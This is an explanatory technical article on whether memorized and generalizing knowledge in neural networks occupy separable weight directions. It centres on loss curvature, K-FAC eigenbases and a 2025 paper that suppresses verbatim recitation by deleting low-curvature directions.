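# Separating memorizing from generalizing weight directions by loss curvature and spectral decomposition

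## What do memorization, loss curvature and weight directions mean?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Training runs examples through the network and shifts each weight a little in whatever direction reduces the error. In this way the network learns general rules that also work on new examples, but it also memorizes details that help with only one example. Since about 2022, researchers have studied whether these two kinds of learning occupy different parts of the weights. If they do, someone could find the memorized part, and perhaps delete it, without a list of everything the network has memorized.

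The central paper is *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. They split a language model's weight matrices into simple pieces, ranked the pieces by how strongly the model's error reacts to changes in each, and deleted the low-ranking ones. The edited model stopped reciting most of the training text it had memorized, but it also got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts. Interpreting this result requires a definition of memorization that a program can check and some linear algebra.

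### Rote learning, in text and in images

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Under greedy decoding, the model always picks the most likely token. The standard test for verbatim memorization, described in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022), splits a passage of training data into a prefix and a suffix, gives the model the prefix, and counts the suffix as extractable if greedy decoding reproduces it exactly. In the paper's example, the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789", and the number is extractable if the model continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789". Recitation means outputting text that is memorized verbatim in this sense.

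Merullo and colleagues use the same test with a 64-token prefix and a 48-token suffix (one passage of their paper swaps the two lengths). They also test a set of famous historical quotations, for which only the last eight tokens have to match.

A model can pass this test without having memorized the text, because some text is easy to guess. Carlini and colleagues checked for this by giving the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on a different dataset. It still completed about 6% of the sequences, mostly number series, repeated tokens and stock phrases, compared with 40% for a model of similar size trained on the dataset being tested. Longer suffixes are harder to guess. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B with passages written after that data ended. With 10-token suffixes,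 the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, but the expected rate for unseen passages was 1.84%, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization could be predictability. With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

So an exact match is fairly reliable evidence of memorization in the 48-token test and less reliable in the eight-token test. Merullo and colleagues argue that an exact match is stronger evidence for quotations than for ordinary prose, because quotations have a fixed wording. That seems right, but they report no matched set of quotations that the model had never seen.

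Even a long match can come partly from guessing rather than memory. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) deleted from a training set every sequence that a model could complete, then retrained the model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences. Near-duplicates elsewhere in the data explained many of these completions, and simple patterns such as counting explained others. A stricter filter that also removed partial matches reduced the share to about 1%. One of the randomly chosen "memorized" prefixes that Merullo and colleagues print is a list of numbers increasing by ten, which a model could partly continue without having memorized it.

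The test can also miss memorized text. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, point out that a model may give the true suffix a high probability and still not produce it under greedy decoding, because one wrong token is enough to fail. They score the probability of the whole suffix instead. A model that fails the greedy test after an edit may therefore still have much of the text memorized.

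Memorization is much easier to identify in image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of categories. An experimenter can replace some of the training labels with random ones, which is called label noise. No rule connects a photograph of a dog with the randomly drawn label "teapot", so a network that answers "teapot" has memorized that picture. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a standard network on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, with every label random. It reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures and about 10% on new ones, which is chance. On ImageNet, which has over a million pictures in 1,000 categories, a network learned 95.20% of the random labels.

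Merullo and colleagues randomized only 10% of the labels in ImageNet and trained vision transformers, image classifiers with 86 million weights, on the result. Accuracy on new pictures fell from 77.2% without the random labels to 68.7% with them. The set-up is useful because the experimenter knows both the random label and the true label of each relabeled picture. Answering with the random label indicates memorization, and answering with the true one indicates a general rule.

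Language models have no clear line between memorizing and generalizing. Merullo and colleagues give the example that Paris is the capital of France. No amount of reasoning could produce this fact, so in one sense the model has memorized it, but the model can also use it in sentences that never occurred in training. Researchers therefore distinguish verbatim from non-verbatim memorization. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the second term for facts that a question can elicit without reproducing the original text.

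Experiments show that the two kinds can occur separately. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan et al., 2025) trained models on generated documents about invented events, then asked them questions about those events. The models were unlikely to have learned the answers anywhere else. They very often learned a fact without memorizing any document that stated it. Training on bare structured lists of the facts improved the answers least, and training on varied prose about the same events worked better. This suggests that learning a fact means building something that many sentences share, rather than storing a single sentence.

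Still, "not tied to one wording" is only roughly true. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gave 31 models statements that contradicted what they had learned, such as a false capital for a country, and recorded which answer each model gave. Rephrasing the question alone could shift a model's reliance on its memorized answer by up to 80 percentage points. Facts seem to lie somewhere between a recited paragraph and a rule of grammar. Arithmetic is hard to place for similar reasons, because a model might calculate 30 + 60 or might have memorized the sum from seeing it often.

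### The matrices in an MLP block

The language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which processes each position separately. Merullo and colleagues edit only the MLP blocks.

At each position the model holds a vector, a list of numbers called an activation. In OLMo 2 7B, the model they study most, this vector has 4,096 entries and there are 32 layers, as *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists. The MLP block multiplies the vector $x$ by two matrices, the gate projection and the up projection, to get two longer vectors. It bends the first with a smooth function called SiLU, multiplies the two entry by entry (the symbol $\odot$), and brings the result back to the original length with a third matrix,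 the down projection:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big).$$

The name "gate" fits because an entry near zero in the first vector shuts off the matching entry in the second. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) introduced this design, and according to *Prox* (2026) it remains the most widely used of its family in language models. Older MLP blocks, and those in the vision transformers of Merullo and colleagues, have only an up and a down projection.

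The longer vectors in OLMo 2 7B have 11,008 entries, according to the model's technical report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). Each projection is therefore a 4,096 by 11,008 table of about 45 million weights. Across 32 layers, with three projections each, that makes 4.3 billion weights, well over half the model.

### A matrix as a sum of directions

Nobody can read 45 million numbers one at a time, and a single entry usually means little by itself. It helps to write the matrix as a sum of simpler ones. Take

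$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each matrix on the right has rank one, which means that all its rows are multiples of a single row. Any rank-one matrix is the outer product $uv^\top$ of two vectors. Multiplying it by an input $x$ gives $uv^\top x = (v \cdot x)\,u$, so the output is always $u$ scaled by how much of $v$ is in the input. A weight direction is a rank-one matrix that forms one component of a weight matrix.

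In the example, the first component responds only to the part of the input along $(1,1)$ and the second only to the part along $(1,-1)$. If we delete the second component, the input $(1,1)$ still gives $(4,4)$, but $(1,-1)$ now gives zero instead of $(2,-2)$. Every edit of this type is based on the idea that removing a direction removes the response to one input pattern without changing the response to patterns perpendicular to it.

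But the split above is only one of many. The same $W$ is also the sum of its two columns,

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix},$$

and both of these have rank one as well. Deleting one of them would damage quite different inputs. In general, one may choose any set of perpendicular unit vectors $u_i$ for the output side and any set $v_j$ for the input side (each such set is a basis) and write

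$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j.$$

The coefficient $C_{ij}$ is the amount of the direction $u_i v_j^\top$ in the matrix. In the ordinary coordinate basis, the coefficients are the matrix entries 3, 1, 1 and 3. Changing the basis doesn't change the network's behaviour, but it does change which pieces can be deleted, so a claim that "memorization lives in certain directions" is always relative to a particular basis.

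The singular value decomposition (SVD) uses the pair of bases that gives the fewest terms. Every matrix has a pair of bases in which all coefficients are zero except those that pair the first $u$ with the first $v$, the second with the second, and so on. The remaining coefficients are the singular values, which are by convention nonnegative and in descending order. The first split of $W$ above is its SVD, with singular values 4 and 2 once the vectors are scaled to length one. For a projection in OLMo 2 7B, the SVD has at most 4,096 terms, while a general pair of bases gives 45 million. Dropping the terms with the smallest singular values changes the matrix's entries as little as possible (in total squared change) for the number of terms dropped, so engineers have long used the SVD for compression.

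### Loss and its curvature

Singular values measure how much a weight matrix scales inputs along each direction, but not whether the direction matters to what the network does. To find that out, one has to look at the loss.

The loss is the number that training is designed to reduce. For a language model, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a text. The exponential of the loss is the perplexity, and lower is better. Merullo and colleagues report a perplexity of 19.04 for the unedited OLMo 2 7B on held-out text, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 19 equally likely tokens. Perplexity is a coarse check that an edit has not badly damaged the model, because damage to a narrow skill such as addition barely changes an average over general prose.

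Now think of the loss as a landscape over all possible settings of the weights. The gradient is the vector of slopes, one for each weight, and training goes downhill against it until the ground is nearly level. What remains is the shape of the ground around that point. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language companion to the paper, draws it as a basin that is steep along one axis and flat along the other. With two weights $a$ and $b$, such a bowl might be

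$$L(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(100\,a^2 + b^2).$$

At the minimum, the gradient is zero along both $a$ and $b$, but a step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 along $a$ and by only 0.005 along $b$. The steps differ because the second derivative of the loss is 100 along $a$ and 1 along $b$. Loss curvature is this second derivative along a direction in weight space.

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss, including the mixed ones. For a small step $\delta$ from a level point, the loss rises by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$. In the bowl above, $H$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Turning the bowl by 30 degrees makes the mixed entries nonzero, and the steep axis no longer lines up with either weight, but it is still an eigenvector of $H$. An eigenvector is a direction $v$ that $H$ scales without turning, $Hv = \lambda v$, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$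 is the curvature along that direction. Sorting the eigenvectors from largest to smallest eigenvalue therefore orders the bowl's axes from steepest to flattest.

A rank-one matrix with the same shape as the weight matrix $W$ is a direction in the space of weights, and the loss has some curvature as $W$ moves along it. The full Hessian is too large to compute directly, with about two thousand trillion entries for a single projection of 45 million weights. Merullo and colleagues therefore use an approximation called K-FAC, which estimates the Hessian's eigenvectors and eigenvalues from two much smaller matrices. The estimated eigenvectors are rank-one weight directions, and Goodfire describes the decomposition as rewriting the weight matrix in that basis.

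### Two ways to rank the directions

Weight directions can be ranked in two natural ways. The SVD ranks them by their size in the matrix and requires only the weights. Ranking them by their effect on the loss also requires a sample of data, because a direction affects the loss only if inputs activate it.

Ordering components by size and ordering them by curvature can give very different results. The matrix $W$ has its larger component along $(1,1)$ and its smaller one along $(1,-1)$. Suppose that 99 inputs in 100 point along $(1,-1)$ and one in 100 along $(1,1)$, all of length one, and that the loss is half the average squared change in the output. The curvature is then 0.01 along the larger component and 0.99 along the smaller. Deleting the larger component raises the loss by 0.08, while deleting the smaller one raises it by 1.98, about 25 times as much. The increase depends on the square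 of the component's coefficient as well as the curvature, so deleting a large component can raise the loss noticeably even where the curvature is low. In a trained network the two orderings may agree better, since training fits the weights to the data.

Weight directions can be ordered by size, using singular values, or by their effect on the loss, using curvature. Researchers who study size look for learned structure by comparing the singular values of trained weights with the range that the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts for a random matrix. For both orderings, the question is whether the ordering separates rote learning from general rules, with recited passages and random labels depending mostly on directions at one end and broadly useful skills on directions at the other. Even if it does, some doubt remains, because a direction can have little effect on the loss simply because few inputs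 use it, and some rarely used knowledge is not memorized by rote.

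## Why is a memorized example sharp when memorizing directions are flat on average?

Merullo and colleagues suppress recitation by deleting directions with low curvature, although earlier research found that the loss curves unusually sharply around examples a network has memorized. They accept this finding but point out that it concerns one example at a time, whereas they rank directions by curvature averaged over a large sample of data. A direction that matters a great deal to one passage and not at all to any other can look flat in the average.

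This explanation is mostly right, but the earlier research measured a different kind of curvature, and averaging is only one of the reasons memorized examples look flat.

### Curvature around single pictures

To check whether curvature tracks memorization, researchers need a measure of memorization that doesn't itself involve curvature. The usual choice comes from Vitaly Feldman, who in 2019 proposed comparing networks that trained on an example with networks that didn't. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, write his score as

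$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr[h_S(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr[h_{S\setminus i}(x_i) = y_i].$$

Here $x_i$ is a picture and $y_i$ its label, $h_S$ is a network trained on the whole training set $S$, and $h_{S\setminus i}$ is a network trained without example $i$. The probabilities are over random training runs. An ordinary photograph of a cat scores near 0, because networks label it correctly even without training on it. A cat photograph labeled "teapot" scores near 1 if networks give that label only when they have trained on it. Feldman and Zhang later published scores for ImageNet and for CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, which required training thousands of networks.

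In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023) looked for a substitute that needed less computation. They kept the weights fixed and measured how the loss curves as the pixels of a picture change, which is called input curvature. To estimate it, they shifted each pixel up or down by 0.001 at random and measured how much the gradient with respect to the pixels changed. The squared length of that change, averaged over ten random patterns, is proportional to an estimate of the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the input Hessian, so they did not have to compute the Hessian itself. They repeated this throughout training and averaged the results.

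Curvature scores from a single training run had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with Feldman and Zhang's memorization scores on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet, where 1 would mean the two lists of scores are proportional. These figures are weaker evidence of agreement than they look, because curvature scores are never negative and memorization scores rarely are. Two unrelated lists of positive numbers whose standard deviations equal their means would have a cosine similarity of about 0.5.

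Garg and colleagues ran a more convincing test using label noise. They mislabeled 1% of the pictures in CIFAR-10 and trained a network until it had learned all the labels. A randomly chosen mislabeled picture had higher curvature than a randomly chosen clean one 97.4% of the time. With 10% wrong labels the figure was 92.9%, and on CIFAR-100 it ranged from 90.9% to 84.3%. Ranking the CIFAR-10 pictures by the network's lack of confidence in their labels did worse, at 84.2% and 81.5%.

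Input curvature also revealed an unexpected error in the datasets. When Garg and colleagues trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), 36 of the 60 CIFAR-100 pictures with the highest curvature were duplicates with conflicting labels. Duplicates with the same label did not have unusually high curvature. So input curvature may respond to conflict between a picture and its neighbors. Such conflict often forces a network to memorize, but it is not the same as memorization.

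### What the theory and later tests add

Ravikumar and colleagues tried to explain the correlation with a theorem. Under several assumptions about the training method, they prove that with high probability

$$|\mathrm{mem}(i)| \le \frac{1}{L}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Curv}(x_i;\, S\setminus i)\big] + c_1,$$

where $L$ is the largest possible loss, Curv is the input curvature, and $c_1$ is the same for every example. This is an upper bound. If $c_1$ is small, low curvature rules out strong memorization, but high curvature doesn't establish it. The curvature in the theorem also belongs to networks trained *without* the example. The theorem therefore concerns how sharp the loss is around a picture that the network has never seen, and it leaves open how sharp the loss is once the network has memorized it.

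The constant $c_1$ is also a problem because parts of it grow with the size of the training set. One part is $2(m-1)\Delta/L$, where $m$ is the number of training examples and $\Delta$ limits how far the network's average loss can be from the best achievable. A memorization score can't exceed 1, so for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100, the bound is informative only if $\Delta$ is less than about a hundred-thousandth of $L$, which is unlikely for real networks.

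The experiment is therefore stronger evidence than the theorem. Ravikumar and colleagues used 1,000 CIFAR-100 networks and 100 ImageNet networks that Feldman and Zhang had trained on random 70% subsets of the data. They averaged each picture's input curvature across the networks at the end of training, sorted the pictures into 50 bins by memorization score, and plotted the highest curvature in each bin. The points lay close to a line, except at the extremes. This plot shows that the highest curvature rises with memorization, but not how well curvature predicts the memorization of a single picture.

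Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* that the prediction can fail for single pictures. Diffusion models generate pictures by starting from noise and removing it step by step, and some output near-copies of their training pictures. Sule and colleagues trained diffusion models on 128 to 4,096 ImageNet pictures, and on 128 or 10,240 photographs of faces. At intervals, they generated 10,000 pictures and counted those that were much closer to one training picture than to any other.

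Average input curvature on the training pictures rose along with the fraction of copies. Curvature on held-out pictures rose with it at first, then diverged. In the face models, this happened at about the step where copying began to accelerate. The ordinary loss on held-out pictures kept falling in the ImageNet models, so it did not reveal the copying. The results for individual pictures were weaker. When copying began, the pictures that the model copied had higher curvature than the rest. But once a model reproduced all its training pictures, the curvature of a picture did not predict how often the model output it.

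Sule and colleagues conclude that average curvature is informative about the whole model, but that studying an individual picture requires comparing models trained with and without it. They prove a bound for this comparison. Like the bound from Ravikumar and colleagues, it uses the curvature of the model trained without the picture. To test it, they removed the ten most-copied pictures from a training set and retrained. The curvature at those pictures roughly followed the difference in loss between the two models until late in training. Then, under heavy overfitting, the curvature rose while the loss difference kept falling.

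### Curvature in the input and in the weights

The earlier papers measured curvature with respect to the input pixels, whereas Merullo and colleagues rank directions in the weights. They acknowledge this difference in a footnote but say it doesn't matter for their point. They reason that a model is brittle at an example it has memorized exactly, so disturbing either the input or the weights that process it would make the loss jump.

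The loss's curvature with respect to the input and its curvature with respect to the weights may often be related, but they can differ greatly. Take a model with a single weight $w$, an input $x$, a target $y$ and the loss $\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}(wx-y)^2$. The second derivative of the loss is $w^2$ with respect to the input and $x^2$ with respect to the weight. With $w = 10$ and $x = 0.1$, the input curvature is 100 and the weight curvature is 0.01.

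The same thing happens in a weight matrix. Let $a$ be the activation entering the matrix $W$, and let $B$ contain the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the output $Wa$. The curvature with respect to $a$ is then $W^\top B W$. The curvature along the weight direction $uv^\top$ is

$$(v\cdot a)^2\;(u^\top B u).$$

Both curvatures contain $B$, so an example with a large $B$ tends to have high curvature in both pixel space and weight space. But the weight curvature also contains $(v \cdot a)^2$, which measures how much of $v$ is in the activation $a$. An example that doesn't activate $v$ adds nothing to the curvature along $v$, however sharp the loss is around that example in pixel space.

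Sule and colleagues prove that the slope of the loss with respect to the input can be large only if either the loss itself or its slope with respect to the first layer's weights is large. This result concerns slopes rather than curvature and covers only the first layer, so we can infer little from it about MLP blocks deep inside a transformer.

Tokens are discrete, so testing how a language model responds to small input changes requires perturbing the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, did something similar with small transformers trained on artificial grammars. In one grammar, tokens of class M always came before tokens of class N. Early in training, the model correctly predicted class N after an invented token at the center of class M. After very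 long training, the largest model gave class N a very low probability after such a token, although it still did well after real M tokens. Memorization had apparently made its predictions depend on the exact positions of tokens it had seen. This fits the idea of sharpness in the input, but Wang and colleagues measured predictions rather than curvature. None of these studies measures weight curvature around a passage that a language model has memorized.

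### Averaging makes rare directions flat

Even if the loss on a memorized example curves sharply along the weight direction that memorizes it, the training loss can be flat along that direction. The training loss is an average over examples, so its curvature along any direction is the average of the examples' curvatures.

Suppose a model has memorized one of its 1,000 training examples using a weight direction that no other example activates. Along this direction, the memorized example has a curvature of 100 and the other 999 have zero. Along another direction, which the model uses for a general skill, every example has a curvature of 1.

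| Direction | Curvature for each example that uses it | Examples that use it | Average curvature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memorized, one copy | 100 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Memorized, 20 copies | 100 | 20 | 2 |
| Shared | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |

The memorized example's loss is 100 times as sharp along its own direction as along the shared one. When the loss is averaged over all examples, that direction is one tenth as sharp as the shared one, so an edit that deletes the flattest directions would delete it first. Merullo and colleagues describe this reversal.

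The table also implies that if 20 of the 1,000 examples are copies of the same text, the memorized direction has higher average curvature than the shared one, so the edit should spare it. Heavily duplicated text should therefore survive the edit better than text that occurs once. This would be an awkward limitation, because Sule and colleagues note that previous work attributes the copying of particular examples to duplicates in the training data.

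In the table, a duplicated text has to fill more than 1% of the dataset for its direction to be sharper on average than the shared one, because its direction is 100 times as sharp on that text. A passage with 1,000 copies among a billion training sequences fills only a millionth of the data, so its direction would have to be more than a million times as sharp. Ordinary duplication probably isn't enough, but a software license that appears at the top of a great many files might be.

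Merullo and colleagues estimate curvature from about 20 million tokens in sequences of 512, or roughly 39,000 sequences. Most passages that the model has memorized probably don't occur in this sample. The directions for these passages get a low rank because the text in the sample hardly uses them, and the sharpness of the passages themselves is not part of the calculation.

The published results fit the prediction only loosely. After the edit, the 7B model still completed 16.1% of famous quotations, which presumably occur many times in the training data, but only 3.4% of the memorized passages in the main test set. However, the quotation test requires only eight matching tokens, and Merullo and colleagues chose which layers to edit using passages like those in the main test set. They also removed near-identical passages from that set, but we can't tell from this how often each remaining passage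 occurs in the training data.

### Dilution, not cancellation

Merullo and colleagues explain the flatness somewhat differently. They write that the sharp directions of individual examples "largely cancel in the average", but this can't happen with the quantity they actually compute.

K-FAC approximates the Fisher information matrix, which researchers use as a stand-in for the Hessian. To compute the Fisher matrix, one runs an example through the model, samples a label (for text, a next token) from the model's own predicted probabilities, and takes the gradient $g$ of that label's log-probability with respect to the weights. The Fisher matrix is the average of $gg^\top$ over many examples and samples. Along a direction $v$, each sample therefore contributes $(g\cdot v)^2$, which can't be negative.

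Gradients themselves can cancel. If two examples have slopes of 10 and −10 along the same direction, the average slope is zero. But the squares are both 100, and so is their average. A memorized example's contribution to the Fisher matrix gets divided by the number of examples, and nothing from another example can subtract from it. The word for this is dilution. (The exact Hessian of a single example can have negative curvature along some directions, so with that matrix some cancellation would be possible.)

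Suppose the model has memorized 100 of the 1,000 examples, each with its own direction, along which that example's curvature is 100. Averaged over all the examples, each direction has a curvature of only 0.1, but together the 100 directions add up to 10, ten times the curvature of the shared direction. If the contributions canceled, this total would be close to zero. Merullo and colleagues' phrase "low-curvature background" is accurate for each direction separately, but the background can still hold much of the total curvature.

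### Certainty makes memorized examples flat too

A memorized example is flat even without averaging if the model is certain enough of its prediction.

To see why, consider a model that chooses between two labels and gives the first one probability $p$. Let $s$ be the difference between the scores it computes for the two labels. The slope of the log-probability with respect to $s$ is $1-p$ if the random draw produces the first label and $-p$ if it produces the second. The first happens with probability $p$ and the second with probability $1-p$, so the average squared slope is

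$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

This is 0.25 when $p = 0.5$, about 0.01 when $p = 0.99$, and about 0.001 when $p = 0.999$. With many labels, the same calculation gives the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, where $p$ is now the list of all the predicted probabilities. The contribution of example $i$ to the Fisher matrix is

$$F_i = J_i^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J_i,$$

where $J_i$ records how each score changes with each weight. As one probability approaches 1, the matrix in the middle approaches zero, and unless $J_i$ grows fast enough to compensate, the whole contribution vanishes. The exact Hessian contains an additional term, but that one is proportional to the gap between the predicted probabilities and the true label, so it also shrinks as the model becomes certain of the right answer.

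The model is nearly certain on a fully memorized example, so the loss on that example has almost no curvature at the trained weights. But changing the weights can still raise the loss sharply. Suppose the model gives the memorized label a probability of 0.99, and a step of length 1 along some weight direction lowers the score difference by 10. The curvature along that direction is $10^2 \times 0.0099$, or about 1, compared with 25 at $p = 0.5$. An estimate from the slope and curvature at the starting point has the loss rising from 0.01 to about 0.6. The loss actually rises to 5.4, because the model becomes less certain along the way and the loss becomes much steeper.

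Calling a memorized example "sharp" is misleading if the word means that the loss has a large second derivative where training ended. The jump in loss that Merullo and colleagues describe comes from larger changes to the weights. Deleting a direction is one such change, so it can destroy a memory even though the loss looked flat near the trained weights.

Garg and colleagues found the same effect with input curvature. On CIFAR-100, the average curvature of the training pictures rose until about epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when the network began to overfit, and then fell. They attribute the fall to the network's certainty, since once it has every picture right, further training only pushes its scores further apart, and small changes to a picture no longer affect the prediction much. Their memorization score therefore averages curvature over all the training epochs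 instead of using the final network, so it partly reflects how sharp the loss was while the network was still learning the example.

Memorized pictures were still sharper than other training pictures at the end of training. In every epoch that Garg and colleagues measured, the pictures with the highest Feldman–Zhang scores had higher curvature than the training set as a whole, and Ravikumar and colleagues found their trend in fully trained networks. Perhaps networks remain less certain of pictures they had to memorize. The ranking by lack of confidence is consistent with this, since it picked out mislabeled pictures much better than chance. But these results support only the claim that memorized pictures are sharper than other training pictures. On unseen pictures, curvature kept rising throughout training while it fell on the training set. In *Curvature Clues*, Ravikumar, Soufleri and Roy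 study this difference as a way to tell whether a network trained on a given picture.

In the diffusion models of Sule and colleagues, by contrast, curvature on the training pictures rose as copying increased. Their loss is a squared error, which doesn't flatten as a model becomes certain, so the difference fits the explanation. However, the two kinds of model also differ in many other ways.

Certainty also weakens the prediction about duplicates, because extra copies can make the model more certain and so lower the curvature of each copy. Suppose the memorized example in the table had its curvature of 100 when the model gave the right answer a probability of 0.5. If 20 copies raise that probability to 0.99, the curvature of each copy falls to about 4, and the average along the memorized direction is 0.08 instead of 2. It would then take more than 250 copies among the 1,000 examples for the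 memorized direction to have a higher average curvature than the shared direction. The net effect of adding copies therefore depends on how certain the model becomes. Since OLMo 2's training data is public, someone could count how often each memorized passage occurs in it and check whether the edit spares the most frequent ones.

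## How are a model's weights split by curvature and edited?

Deleting the flattest directions in a weight matrix requires knowing the average curvature along every direction. Since the full Hessian is too large to compute, Merullo and colleagues use Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature (K-FAC), which Martens and Grosse (2015) introduced in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* to speed up training. K-FAC relies on several assumptions, one of which may cause it to rank memorized directions even lower than their true average curvature would.

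### The Fisher matrix instead of the Hessian

In symbols, the Fisher information matrix that K-FAC approximates is

$$F = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p(\hat y \mid x)\;\nabla_\theta \log p(\hat y \mid x)^\top\big],$$

where $\theta$ is the list of all the weights, $x$ is an input from the data, and $\hat y$ is a label sampled from the model.

$F$ has as many entries as the Hessian, but its eigenvalues cannot be negative, which makes it easier to rank directions from steep to flat. Training rarely ends exactly at a minimum of the loss (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026, *Steering by Influence*), so the exact Hessian may have negative curvature along some directions.

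When the loss is a negative log-probability, $F$ is the Hessian on data whose labels the model generated itself. On real data, the Hessian has an extra term proportional to the gap between prediction and label. *EigenDamage* (Wang, Grosse and colleagues, 2019) treats this term as approximately zero at a minimum. In a language model, the gap remains for most tokens because the next word is rarely certain. But the gaps largely cancel in the average if the model's probabilities match how often each token occurs.

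Martens and Grosse warn against using the real labels to compute $F$. Let $p$ be the probability that the earlier two-label model gives the real label. With sampled labels, the average squared slope is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.0099 at both $p = 0.99$ and $p = 0.01$. With the real label, the squared slope is $(1-p)^2$, which is 0.0001 at $p = 0.99$ and 0.98 at $p = 0.01$. An example the model gets badly wrong would then count almost 10,000 times as much as one it confidently gets right. Merullo and colleagues sample the labels, which they note also lets them use unlabeled data.

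### Two small matrices for each weight matrix

The Fisher matrix has an entry for every pair of weights in the model. The version of K-FAC used here keeps only the entries for pairs within the same weight matrix and sets the rest to zero, as if the layers were independent. Martens and Grosse examined this simplification in a small classifier of handwritten digits with 20 units in each hidden layer. They found that it approximated the Fisher matrix itself rather poorly but approximated the inverse, which they needed for training, reasonably well.

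Merullo and colleagues use the Fisher matrix and not its inverse. The simplification does no harm to the ranking within one weight matrix, since that depends only on the matrix's own block of $F$. But in OLMo 2 7B they edit six weight matrices together. If $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the changes to two of them, the loss rises by about

$$\tfrac12\,\delta_1^\top F_{11}\,\delta_1 + \tfrac12\,\delta_2^\top F_{22}\,\delta_2 + \delta_1^\top F_{12}\,\delta_2,$$

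and the simplification drops the last term. The gate and up projections of a layer seem especially likely to interact in this way, because the MLP block multiplies their outputs together.

A single block is still too large, but it has a useful structure. Let $a$ be the activation entering the weight matrix $W$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the output $Wa$. A small change in the weight $W_{ij}$ changes output $i$ in proportion to $a_j$, so the slope of the loss along that weight is $g_i a_j$. The gradient with respect to the whole matrix is therefore $ga^\top$, which has rank one. Its component along a weight direction $uv^\top$ is $(u\cdot g)(v\cdot a)$, and the average curvature along that direction is

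$$\mathbb{E}\big[(u\cdot g)^2\,(v\cdot a)^2\big].$$

K-FAC replaces this average of a product with a product of two averages:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(u\cdot g)^2\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[(v\cdot a)^2\big] = (u^\top G u)\,(v^\top A v), \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top],\quad A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top].$$

The approximation for the whole block is $F_W \approx G \otimes A$, where $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, a large matrix in which every entry of $G$ multiplies a full copy of $A$. The order of the factors depends on how the weights are arranged in a list. For a gate projection in OLMo 2 7B, $G$ is 11,008 by 11,008 and $A$ is 4,096 by 4,096, so together they have 138 million entries.

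The eigenvectors of the block also come from these two matrices. Multiplying the approximate block by a weight direction $X$ gives $GXA$. If $u$ is an eigenvector of $G$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, and $v$ is an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $\mu$, then

$$G\,(uv^\top)\,A = \lambda\mu\; uv^\top.$$

Each pair of eigenvectors gives a rank-one weight direction, and K-FAC estimates the curvature along it as the product of the two eigenvalues. Solving two moderately sized eigenvalue problems gives all 45 million directions and their estimated curvatures. These directions together are called the Kronecker-factored eigenbasis.

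Merullo and colleagues call $A$ and $G$ covariance matrices, but they don't subtract the mean. If the activations have a large component that is the same for every input, that component will dominate the top eigenvector of $A$ even though it carries no information about the input.

### When activations and gradients rise together

Separating the two averages is exact only if $(u\cdot g)^2$ and $(v\cdot a)^2$ are uncorrelated. Martens and Grosse call this a major approximation and doubt that any realistic set of assumptions would make it exact. *Eigenvalue Corrected Noisy Natural Gradient* (2018) cites a later proof that it is exact for deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions between their layers. In the original digit classifier, the approximation reproduced the coarse structure of the Fisher matrix.

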